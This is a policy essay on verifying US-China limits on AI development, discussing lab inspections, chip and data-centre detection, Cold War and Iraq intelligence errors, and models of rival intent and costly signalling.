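To verify a cap on large training runs, inspectors wouldn't have to tell military from civilian use, but they would have to tell training from other work on the same chips, which is difficult from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can't reliably check compliance with rules on AI development through its own intelligence gathering alone, although satellites can help it understand the broad shape of a rival's chip and power infrastructure. So AI limits, unlike SALT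 I, probably can't be verified without cooperation.

States could make cooperation less risky by changing what inspectors would find. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a visit to a data centre reveals less about the armed forces. This separation would be deliberate, whereas the Soviet Union did not move its missiles into silos to help American analysts. Separating the sites gets harder as the armed forces come to rely on the same data centres, and the history of spacecraft suggests that the chance to do so may not last.

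### American and Chinese data centres and laboratories

Outsiders can easily detect large AI data centres in a country that isn't trying to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, uses a detection threshold of about 10,000 "H100-equivalents", or the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This figure comes from a single study based on open sources, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not how small a detectable site could be. The survey also lists active concealment as a subject that needs much more research, and this gap matters most for a closed society.

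American data centre developers leave extensive public records. They need local permits and grid connections, neighbours and journalists write about their sites, and listed companies report what they spend. Listed Chinese companies publish accounts too, but Chinese officials have much more power to keep a site out of the news. An American analyst who finds no reports of a secret Chinese data centre has therefore learned less than a Chinese analyst who finds no reports of a secret American one.

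AI laboratories don't fit this pattern. Leading American firms used to publish more about how they built their models, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges their employees to push for them to do so again. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves) secret, while Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have let anyone download the weights of many of their models and have published technical papers alongside them. Some Chinese firms also receive foreign visitors. A group of American and British specialists spent nine days in 2026 at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies, although *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression.

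On technical methods, the usual asymmetry is partly reversed. But published work does little to settle the doubts that verification is meant to address. When DeepSeek releases a model, foreigners learn what DeepSeek has finished and chosen to share, but nothing about a training run that a ministry or an army laboratory has kept secret. Washington would have the same reason to ask for inspections even if every Chinese company published everything.

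The risks of admitting inspectors may have shifted further. American firms keep valuable training methods secret from one another as well as from China, and an inspector from a rival state would see them. Chinese firms also have methods to protect, and their internal records probably show how they censor content and what officials ask of them, which Beijing would not want foreigners to read. Both governments could therefore take the Soviet Union's Cold War position on inspectors, each for its own reasons.

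Neither side has much reason to assume that the other would use access only for its intended purpose. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They made this point in support of the talks, but a Chinese security official could use it to argue against letting Americans into a laboratory.

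### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, and argue that the resulting exposure would do little harm. In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published a week later, argues that those tools already exist.

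The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could also read, but not alter, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. According to the proposal, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so they would only have to share what they collect. Inspectors could question staff and use AI agents to search the records for violations. This would let them enforce quite detailed rules. To limit automated AI research, for instance, they could check what each computing job is for, starting with those that use the most computing power. They could also cap how long AI agents work without supervision.

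Choussat and Khoja admit that each country's companies would become transparent to the other's inspectors, but argue that this wouldn't be "much of a change from the status quo". Researchers already move between firms, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. States can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks, and plant spyware in equipment before it is delivered. If a country tried to race ahead in secret, its rival would soon have the same methods.

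*23 low-regret recommendations* gives this some support, saying that leading firms in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical measures. But a government could accept that and still refuse whole-lab inspection. Harack and colleagues agree that an inspection would do no further damage if the rival's spies had already learned everything it might accidentally reveal, but they call that situation hypothetical. Leaks are partial, late and risky to obtain, whereas an inspector with a login would see nearly everything on the day it happened. Read-only access prevents sabotage but not copying, and the records could show an intelligence service where the company's defences are weak.

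Secrets may also leak more easily from America to China than the other way. The proposal's most specific example of a leak is pressure on Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories. If the leaks are unequal in this way, inspection would reveal more new information about Chinese firms than about American ones, and Beijing would have the stronger reason to refuse it.

Choussat and Khoja also cite the precedent of American and Russian inspectors, who entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. This is better evidence for narrow inspections than for broad ones, because the inspectors didn't read the warhead designers' correspondence. The United States had also dropped its demand for unlimited access after considering the consequences at home.

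There are also practical doubts about inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Whole-lab inspection would avoid some of these problems by continuously reading the companies' own logs, but a state that wanted to cheat could tamper with the logs.

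Choussat and Khoja say that if a state refused access, its rival could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures would punish a refusal whatever its motive. Iraq's refusals had more to do with protecting Saddam than with hiding weapons, and a government might keep foreigners out of a military AI laboratory for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

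The proposal is more plausible in a crisis, which is when it predicts governments would want it. If AI had just caused mass unemployment or a near-disaster, each side would value a working agreement much more, and a large enough g can outweigh the loss of many secrets.

Other researchers are trying to limit what inspectors see. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026 by the engineering firm Amodo, describes tools that would check a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips are running only finished models, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. According to the paper, the inspected company could withhold its model weights, training data and customer data. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusions. Its work is still at the pilot stage, with a system built around a single rack of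 Nvidia chips. A partner company, Lucid Computing, is looking for failures by letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results.

Harack and colleagues think such methods could make rules on data centres verifiable within a few years, if states put serious effort into building special hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers treat human oversight, technical proofs and checks on infrastructure as complementary (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

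Narrow tools and whole-lab inspectors both work only at sites that a state has declared. To find hidden sites, Choussat and Khoja would take production and sales records from the main chipmakers, subtract the chips that inspectors have seen, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. Harack and colleagues point out that this count could be wrong if a state were also making chips in secret. Outsiders would find secret production harder to rule out in China than in the United States, so even a treaty with identical inspections would probably leave the US government with more doubt than the Chinese government.

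## How past intelligence errors shape trust in detection

No government knows the true chance that a rival's cheating would escape detection, so each has to act on its own estimate. That estimate depends heavily on how often its intelligence agencies have found hidden programmes before.

Suppose an agency knows of ten secret weapons programmes that rivals have run, and found eight of them in time to respond. From that record, it would estimate q at 0.2. A defector then reveals two more programmes that the agency missed, which raises the estimate to 0.33, since it found only eight of twelve. A government with a tolerance of 0.25 would have signed a treaty before the defector arrived and would refuse it afterwards, although neither its satellites nor its rival has changed. Even 0.33 is probably too low, because the agency can't count programmes that nobody has discovered.

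If a government wrongly accuses a rival of cheating, its allies and its own legislature will want more proof next time. Without that proof, they may not believe the accusation, and detecting the cheating may then be little more useful than missing it. But collecting the proof may take so long that the detection comes too late.

Each error also tends to push the next estimate toward the opposite error. Analysts who have missed a threat start reporting threats on weaker evidence and so raise more false alarms, while those who have raised a false alarm ask for firmer evidence and so miss more. Better sources can reduce both errors, but an agency with the same sources can reduce one only by making more of the other.

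The best-documented errors are American:

| Subject | American estimate | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | 700–800 (projections of 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet long-range missiles in 1961 | Up to 500 (December 1957) | 4 |
| Soviet long-range missiles in mid-1964 | Up to 400 (June 1961) | About 209 |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–89 | A suspected violation of unknown size | A programme employing tens of thousands of people |
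| Iraqi nuclear programme in 1990 | A much smaller effort | Uranium enrichment close to large-scale production |
| Iraqi banned weapons in 2002 | Active programmes | No weapons, and programmes suspended by 1996 |

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s the United States had few sources inside the Soviet Union. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff traces the false "bomber gap" to this lack of information and to mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet air force would want. Analysts also expected it to have 850 refuelling tankers by 1959, although it had never refuelled a plane in the air, and it acquired about 70. Photographs of aircraft factories from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA correct the bomber estimates by 1958.

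By then American officials were worrying about missiles. Until March 1957, their analysts had expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. Then the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and predicted a rapid build-up.

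For a long stretch of 1958 and 1959, the Soviets stopped testing their intercontinental missile. US Air Force intelligence thought this meant the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the missile had problems. Satellite photographs settled the matter during 1961, but that June the Air Force was still predicting up to 1,150 missiles by mid-1965, more than five times the actual number.

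Garthoff blames the missile gap on missing information and on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. Analysts believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to arm more than it needed to. They later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces, and critics of arms control cited this error in the 1970s.

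Neither gap involved cheating, since no treaty limited these weapons. But if a treaty had capped Soviet heavy bombers at 200, the same analysts would have forecast a gross violation by a country that was complying. Better cameras corrected the estimates in both cases, so a government can reasonably trust its agencies more on things they can photograph than on things they can't.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

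The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the work it had promised to give up. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It couldn't prove the charge, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

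The proof came from two defectors and an official admission. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western analysts had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, brought further details to the United States in 1992. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited the programme and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

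Western intelligence had therefore detected a violation but not its size, and hadn't persuaded the doubters. This still counts as a miss for q, because the programme ran for well over a decade before anyone had enough evidence to act on. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what was growing in the fermenters, and an agreement to limit automated AI research would face the same problem.

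In 2001, even after learning of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The Soviet case was probably one reason it doubted that inspections would work. A government that has missed cheating before may conclude that checking is hopeless and refuse a treaty that a more optimistic government would try to strengthen.

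### Iraq

American intelligence made both kinds of error about Iraq, and the first helps to explain the second.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by putting more resources into the nuclear programme and hiding it better. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured recordings of his meetings, describes how he told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Iraq first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986, and in 1987 it formed a group to build a bomb. Israeli intelligence did not learn of the secret enrichment work until 1989, and the United States discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), likened the agency's performance to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Two historians have concluded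 that Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the United Nations kept economic sanctions in place while inspectors checked. Saddam at first ordered work on enrichment to resume, then had the banned weapons destroyed. But he did this in secret, and his officials also destroyed many of the records, so Iraq lost much of the evidence that could have proved its compliance. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told the scientist drafting Iraq's nuclear declaration: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Iraqi leaders expected a short inspection and feared that admitting more would give the United States a pretext to attack.

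In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence about missile warheads filled with biological agents and a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Saddam couldn't be sure what else Kamil would reveal, so he ordered his officials to release everything. They boxed up documents, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Western analysts concluded at the time that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught. In a 2004 review, the CIA judged that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean while saving face.

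After earlier intelligence errors, finding no evidence of banned weapons did little to reassure American analysts. Coe and Vaynman report that in 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Iraq was good at concealment, so analysts expected to find no direct evidence.

A search that finds nothing should reassure analysts less if they think it would probably miss a secret programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start out 80 per cent sure that a programme exists. If they think the search would miss it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower their confidence only to 78 per cent. If they think it would miss 30 per cent of the time, their confidence should fall to 55 per cent, and at 5 per cent it should fall to 17 per cent. The analysts of 2002 had reason to discount a lack of evidence,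 because Iraq had badly fooled them before 1991. But they mistakenly treated their assumption that Iraq was good at hiding things as evidence that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors with enough access could have settled the question, and point out that an American-led team did settle it after the invasion.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had no weapons left to hide. Shortly before they left in 1998, Saddam told his advisers in private, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Historians offer several reasons for the obstruction. One is that inspections threatened Saddam's own security, especially after Kamil's defection, when the inspectors began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes. He also saw no reward for cooperating. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should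 end if Iraq complied on weapons, and in October 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow him. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had ended cooperation that August, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) adds that Iraq's leadership couldn't get sanctions lifted either by confessing or by denying everything, and that it struggled to control its own subordinates. Some officials feared that Saddam would turn on them if they disclosed anything, even with permission. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in the records for the popular postwar theory that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Fear of punishment best explains the lies of the early 1990s, and fear for the regime best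 explains the blocked visits later in the decade.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. Iraq now made what the chief inspector, Hans Blix, recalled as an "almost frantic" effort to find evidence and witnesses, but it had little to show him. The only banned weapons the inspectors had to deal with were missiles that exceeded the range limit by about 30 kilometres. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

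It is less clear how far the intelligence error caused the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. President Bush reportedly told a group of senators in March 2002 that he was going to remove Saddam. If he had already decided, a better intelligence estimate that autumn might not have stopped him.

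### Whether misses weigh more

Some evidence suggests that governments react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. According to Garthoff, Cold War analysts feared underestimates more than overestimates. The failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991 also led to a lasting change in verification. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets its inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work outside a state's declared sites.

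The false alarm of 2002 also had lasting effects, mainly on whether people believed later accusations. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. British intelligence thought it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Parliament refused by 13 votes, and the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged during the debate that Iraq had damaged public trust. Many members also didn't want another war, so the vote doesn't show how much the earlier mistake mattered.

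The record of the 1950s doesn't fit well with the idea that misses always matter more than overestimates. The two errors that had an important influence on national policy, the bomber and missile gaps, were both overestimates. Garthoff lists several other errors from that decade, in both directions, such as expecting too few Soviet medium bombers and too many submarines, and he thinks none of them had such an influence. Errors may matter most when they frighten people, which an overestimate does for as long as people believe it and a miss does only once someone reveals it.

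All this evidence comes from a few famous cases, and historians are more likely to study errors that caused trouble, so it supports only a modest conclusion. A government that has recently discovered that it missed something will probably demand more access or give up on verification altogether. One that has recently raised a false alarm will probably want evidence it can show to others, which inspectors are better at providing than spies.

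### States that cannot check for themselves

The United States corrected its missile estimates with its own satellites. Most governments have nothing comparable and must rely on an ally or an international body.

An ally decides what intelligence to share, and it may be wrong or have its own reasons for making an accusation. Even the United States has had this problem. Its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from a German intelligence source, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. American analysts relied on German reports of what he said, and he later admitted that he had made it up. A small state that relies on an ally would usually find it even harder to check the source.

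States in this position have therefore often asked for shared ways to check compliance. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite agency to monitor arms agreements, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own satellites, didn't support it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty went further. It provides for more than 300 monitoring stations around the world, and every member can receive their data.

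An international inspectorate could reduce the risk that inspections expose a state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle look at everything and report only whether the state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors, and the CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments a reason to distrust them.

States that are poor at detecting cheating don't always demand strong verification. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention could never have checked on the Soviet Union, yet they joined a treaty with no inspectors. Many of them probably expected Soviet cheating to do them little harm, so their tolerance for it was high. A country is likely to insist on shared monitoring only if it can't detect cheating on its own and cheating would also do it serious harm.

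In AI, some states can track the supply of chips more easily than others. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Washington has good relations with these companies' governments and can ask for sales records that Beijing would struggle to get. China would therefore have more reason to want an international body to count the chips, provided Americans didn't dominate it. Britain or India might demand something similar in a US–China agreement, because neither could easily confirm what the two parties reported about each other.

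### Misjudging a rival's AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, which left out earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Many commentators took this figure as the full price of catching up with the American leaders. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

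Other people suspected that DeepSeek had far more computing power than it admitted. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules barred it from buying. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 weaker chips. Both numbers could be right, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one training run.

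These two readings of DeepSeek contradict each other, but either would raise a government's estimate of q. If a few thousand weak chips were enough, a cheater could use a small, easily hidden site. If DeepSeek had secretly acquired 50,000 banned chips, American controls had missed a very large violation.

Outsiders have also misjudged American companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train its models had typically been too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss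 some capable models, and said the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

Overestimating how much compute a rival needs can lead inspectors to look for sites that are too large. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days for a run of 10²⁵. A cheater who could build a dangerous model with the smaller run could use a tenth as many chips or finish in a tenth of the time.

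Knowing the size of a training run may not be enough either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three versions of Claude Sonnet that performed almost identically after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. After further training, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, an improvement that an observer could not have detected even with complete knowledge of the pretraining.

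backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous forum post, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. This is a fair worry, although somewhat overstated. Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest may have used more. The final run also leaves out the compute spent on finding better methods, which a cheater would need too unless it could copy them.

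All these errors were public. Intelligence agencies may have made better estimates in secret, but a rival government has no particular reason to assume they did.

### The chance of finding a hidden data centre

According to recent studies, governments could probably find a very large secret data centre, but their ability to find smaller ones is much less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* sets its detection threshold at 10,000 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts of power, and satellites might miss sites that use less. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. The paper predicts that as the compute needed for a violation falls, searching for hidden sites will fail before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does.

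Counting chips can help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings housing just 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites and a government could find more. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would be about one two-thousandth of the world's stock, so even a count that was 99.9 per cent complete could leave out enough chips for two such clusters.

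Electricity use is another clue, but a state might be able to hide that too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Chips also become about 1.6 times more efficient each year, so the same computing power might need only about 51 megawatts two years later. Inspectors might detect the digging for an underground site but be unable to tell that it was for a data centre. According to the study, spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews are more promising and could be useful within a year. This fits past experience, since defectors exposed both Biopreparat and the remaining secrets of Iraq's programmes.

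Baker and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Inspectors could compare a building with its design plans to look for hidden rooms, and suppliers of specialised data centre equipment could reveal where it went.

These judgements depend on assumptions that a suspicious government might reject. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that no state can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and it leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. It also sets aside legal and commercial obstacles and sovereignty objections, any of which could keep inspectors out of a suspected site.

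A government would also have to decide whether the methods would fail together. Suppose satellites, electricity records, chip sales and human sources each miss half of all hidden data centres. If their failures are independent, a site has about a 6 per cent chance of escaping all four. But a state that put old, untraceable chips underground and ran them on its own generators might defeat the first three at once. The site's chance of escaping detection would then be 50 per cent, because only human sources could reveal it.

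## Beliefs about the rival's intent

Better satellites can improve a government's estimate of q, but no instrument measures p, the chance that the rival will try to cheat, because p depends on what the rival wants. Most governments judge the rival's aims from a general picture of it that they held before negotiations began. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two such pictures in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

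### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, rivals arm mainly from fear. One state builds weapons to protect itself, the other feels threatened and builds more, and both become less safe even though neither wanted to attack. The standard example is the slide into the First World War. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to gain at other states' expense and will exploit any weakness or gap in enforcement, so the main danger is that it will come to doubt their strength or resolve. The standard example is the failure to stop Hitler.

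The models lead to opposite advice. Pressure makes a frightened rival arm faster, while a concession may calm it and bring a concession in return. Pressure makes an opportunist back down, while a concession encourages it to ask for more. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the book points out that in both models, war results when a state wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and appeasement in the deterrence model.

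Two years later, Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how fear alone can keep states from cooperating. Many steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, whatever it intends. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten any country with a coast. Jervis compares disarmament to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters eat well if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who would prefer the stag may still chase a rabbit because he fears another hunter will. Similarly, a state that wants an agreement to last may cheat on it out of fear, so even a firm believer in the spiral model shouldn't set p at zero.

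Much of what a rival might do under an AI agreement fits both models:

| What the rival does | Reading under the spiral model | Reading under the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Complies for two years | It wanted the limits | It is waiting for a better moment |
| Keeps inspectors out of a laboratory | It fears for its secrets | It is hiding a violation |
| Builds more data centres than it needs | It is insuring itself against our cheating | It is preparing to break out |
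| Offers a concession | It wants to reduce tension, so we should respond in kind | Our pressure is working, so we should keep it up |

### What each model implies for verification

The rule q* = g/(p · h) gives a verification standard for each of Jervis's models, though Jervis did not calculate one himself. In a treaty with g at 1 and h at 10, a government that sees its rival as an opportunist might put p at 0.8. Its tolerance is 0.125, so the checks must catch seven attempts out of eight. A government that sees the same rival as frightened might put p at 0.15, which raises its tolerance to 0.67, so checks that catch one attempt in three are enough.

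The two governments would also want different kinds of checks. An opportunist cheats less when it is more likely to be caught, so a government facing one wants surprise visits and firm penalties. A frightened state cheats because it suspects the other side, so it needs to see that the other side is complying. Jervis thinks inspection can help a great deal when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers. But one-sided inspections that expose a frightened state's weaknesses could raise p. A believer in the spiral model therefore has reason to prefer narrow checks that apply equally to both sides.

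A government that is sure of its rival's hostility may never estimate g. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### Feeling vulnerable

States in similar situations can also differ in how vulnerable they feel. Jervis argues that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match the real danger. He divides this feeling into how much a state will sacrifice for extra security and how threatening it thinks the other side is. In the bookkeeping rule, a greater willingness to sacrifice roughly corresponds to a higher h, and a greater perceived threat to a higher p.

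Throughout the period after the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the early years it was also willing to give up more for its security. If France was twice as suspicious as Britain and expected twice as much harm from German cheating, its tolerance would have been a quarter of Britain's. Such a difference, along with the secrets each country wanted to protect, may help explain why France insisted so strongly on inspectors. Jervis doesn't say which country was right. He thinks that in the 1920s France may have worsened the hostility it feared, and that Britain's more relaxed view later led it to conciliate Hitler.

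People in the same government can disagree this way too. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union built one first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. In effect, the two sides had very different values of h for the same rival and the same weapon.

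### Why the evidence seldom settles the matter

At the 1949 US Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis uses the exchange to show how a state can misread its rival. Acheson assumed Moscow knew the alliance was defensive, so he could treat a Soviet objection as a sign of guilt. But a Soviet leader who was truly afraid of NATO would have objected just as strongly.

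Analysts can also disagree about what a refused inspection shows, because they differ on how often innocent states would refuse. Two analysts might each see a 50 per cent chance that a rival is an exploiter before it turns inspectors away. Both think that 90 per cent of exploiters would do this. The first thinks that 80 per cent of innocent states would also refuse, to protect their secrets, so her suspicion rises only to 53 per cent. The second thinks that just 20 per cent of innocent states would refuse, so his suspicion rises to 82 per cent. Iraq's refusals in the 1990s, when it had no banned weapons to hide, suggest that the second analyst could be badly wrong.

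Compliance is even less informative if an exploiter can wait before cheating. Suppose an honest state would certainly comply in the first year, and 95 per cent of exploiters would too. An analyst who starts out 50 per cent sure that the rival is an exploiter should then be 49 per cent sure after a clean first year. A longer record should count for more, but not if the analyst thinks the exploiter is waiting for one particular moment, such as a breakthrough in AI.

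Jervis advised people debating policy to ask themselves what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence for or against their view. Few governments seem to do this, but beliefs sometimes change. By the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of American military officers in one survey thought that Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. But in 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B interpreted Soviet aims largely in line with the deterrence model.

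Jervis also warns against treating the spiral model as the safe choice. A government very alert to the risk of frightening its rival is more likely to mistake an aggressor for an insecure state, as the British did with Hitler.

### Reassurance through costly signals

A state can give its rival better evidence of its intent by doing something that an exploiter would probably avoid. Kydd (2000) works out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* when such signals can succeed between two trustworthy states. His main condition is that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal has to be risky enough to put off an exploiter, but not so risky that an honest, nervous state won't send it.

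Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those tanks.

A signal like this could nearly double an observer's tolerance. Suppose an exploiter would try to cheat 90 per cent of the time and a state that only wants security 10 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks the two types equally likely puts p at 0.5, so with g at 1 and h at 10, its tolerance is 0.2. If the rival then makes a sacrifice that 60 per cent of security-seeking states would make, but only 15 per cent of exploiters, the observer should lower its estimate of the chance that it faces an exploiter from 50 to 20 per cent. That reduces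 p to 0.26 and raises the observer's tolerance to 0.38.

If a gesture is so easy that 55 per cent of exploiters would make it too, it raises tolerance only from 0.20 to 0.21. The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents is probably a gesture of this kind, since a government that intended to cheat on a later treaty would have little reason to refuse it. If an observer is already 95 per cent sure that the rival is an exploiter, even the costly signal would raise its tolerance only from 0.12 to 0.13.

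Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though people in a laboratory don't risk their country's security. Costly signals could be especially hard to send in AI, because a state that paused a large training run to show good faith might permanently lose part of its lead. Gorbachev, by contrast, could have reversed his troop reductions, at least in principle.

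### How political upheaval can help

A state may sign an agreement without first being reassured about its rival's intent. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that doubt about a rival can make an agreement more likely, especially when it comes from political upheaval in the rival's country. A new leader, a scandal or mass unrest gives other governments reason to think their assessment of the rival may be out of date.

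Vaynman assumes that a rival has either a strong or a weak incentive to break an agreement. An observer is sure of its view if it sees a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance that the incentive is strong, and most uncertain if it sees a 50 per cent chance. Upheaval moves observers' estimates toward 50 per cent from either direction, but does not make them see an enemy as a friend. States then reach agreements in two ways, which she calls "risking" and "hedging".

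Risking applies to states that had no agreement because they expected deception. Once they are less sure the rival will cheat, cooperation becomes worth trying, but only with intensive verification, because the rival may well still cheat. In the bookkeeping rule, with g at 1 and h at 10, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the tolerable share of missed attempts from 0.11 to 0.17. A treaty then becomes possible if the best available inspections miss 15 per cent of attempts, but not if they miss more than about 17 per cent.

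Hedging applies to states that trusted each other enough to rely on informal understandings. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.2, their tolerance falls from the maximum of 1 to 0.5. They now want a written agreement, but light monitoring, such as exchanging reports, may be enough. More intrusive checks would cost money and expose secrets without much benefit.

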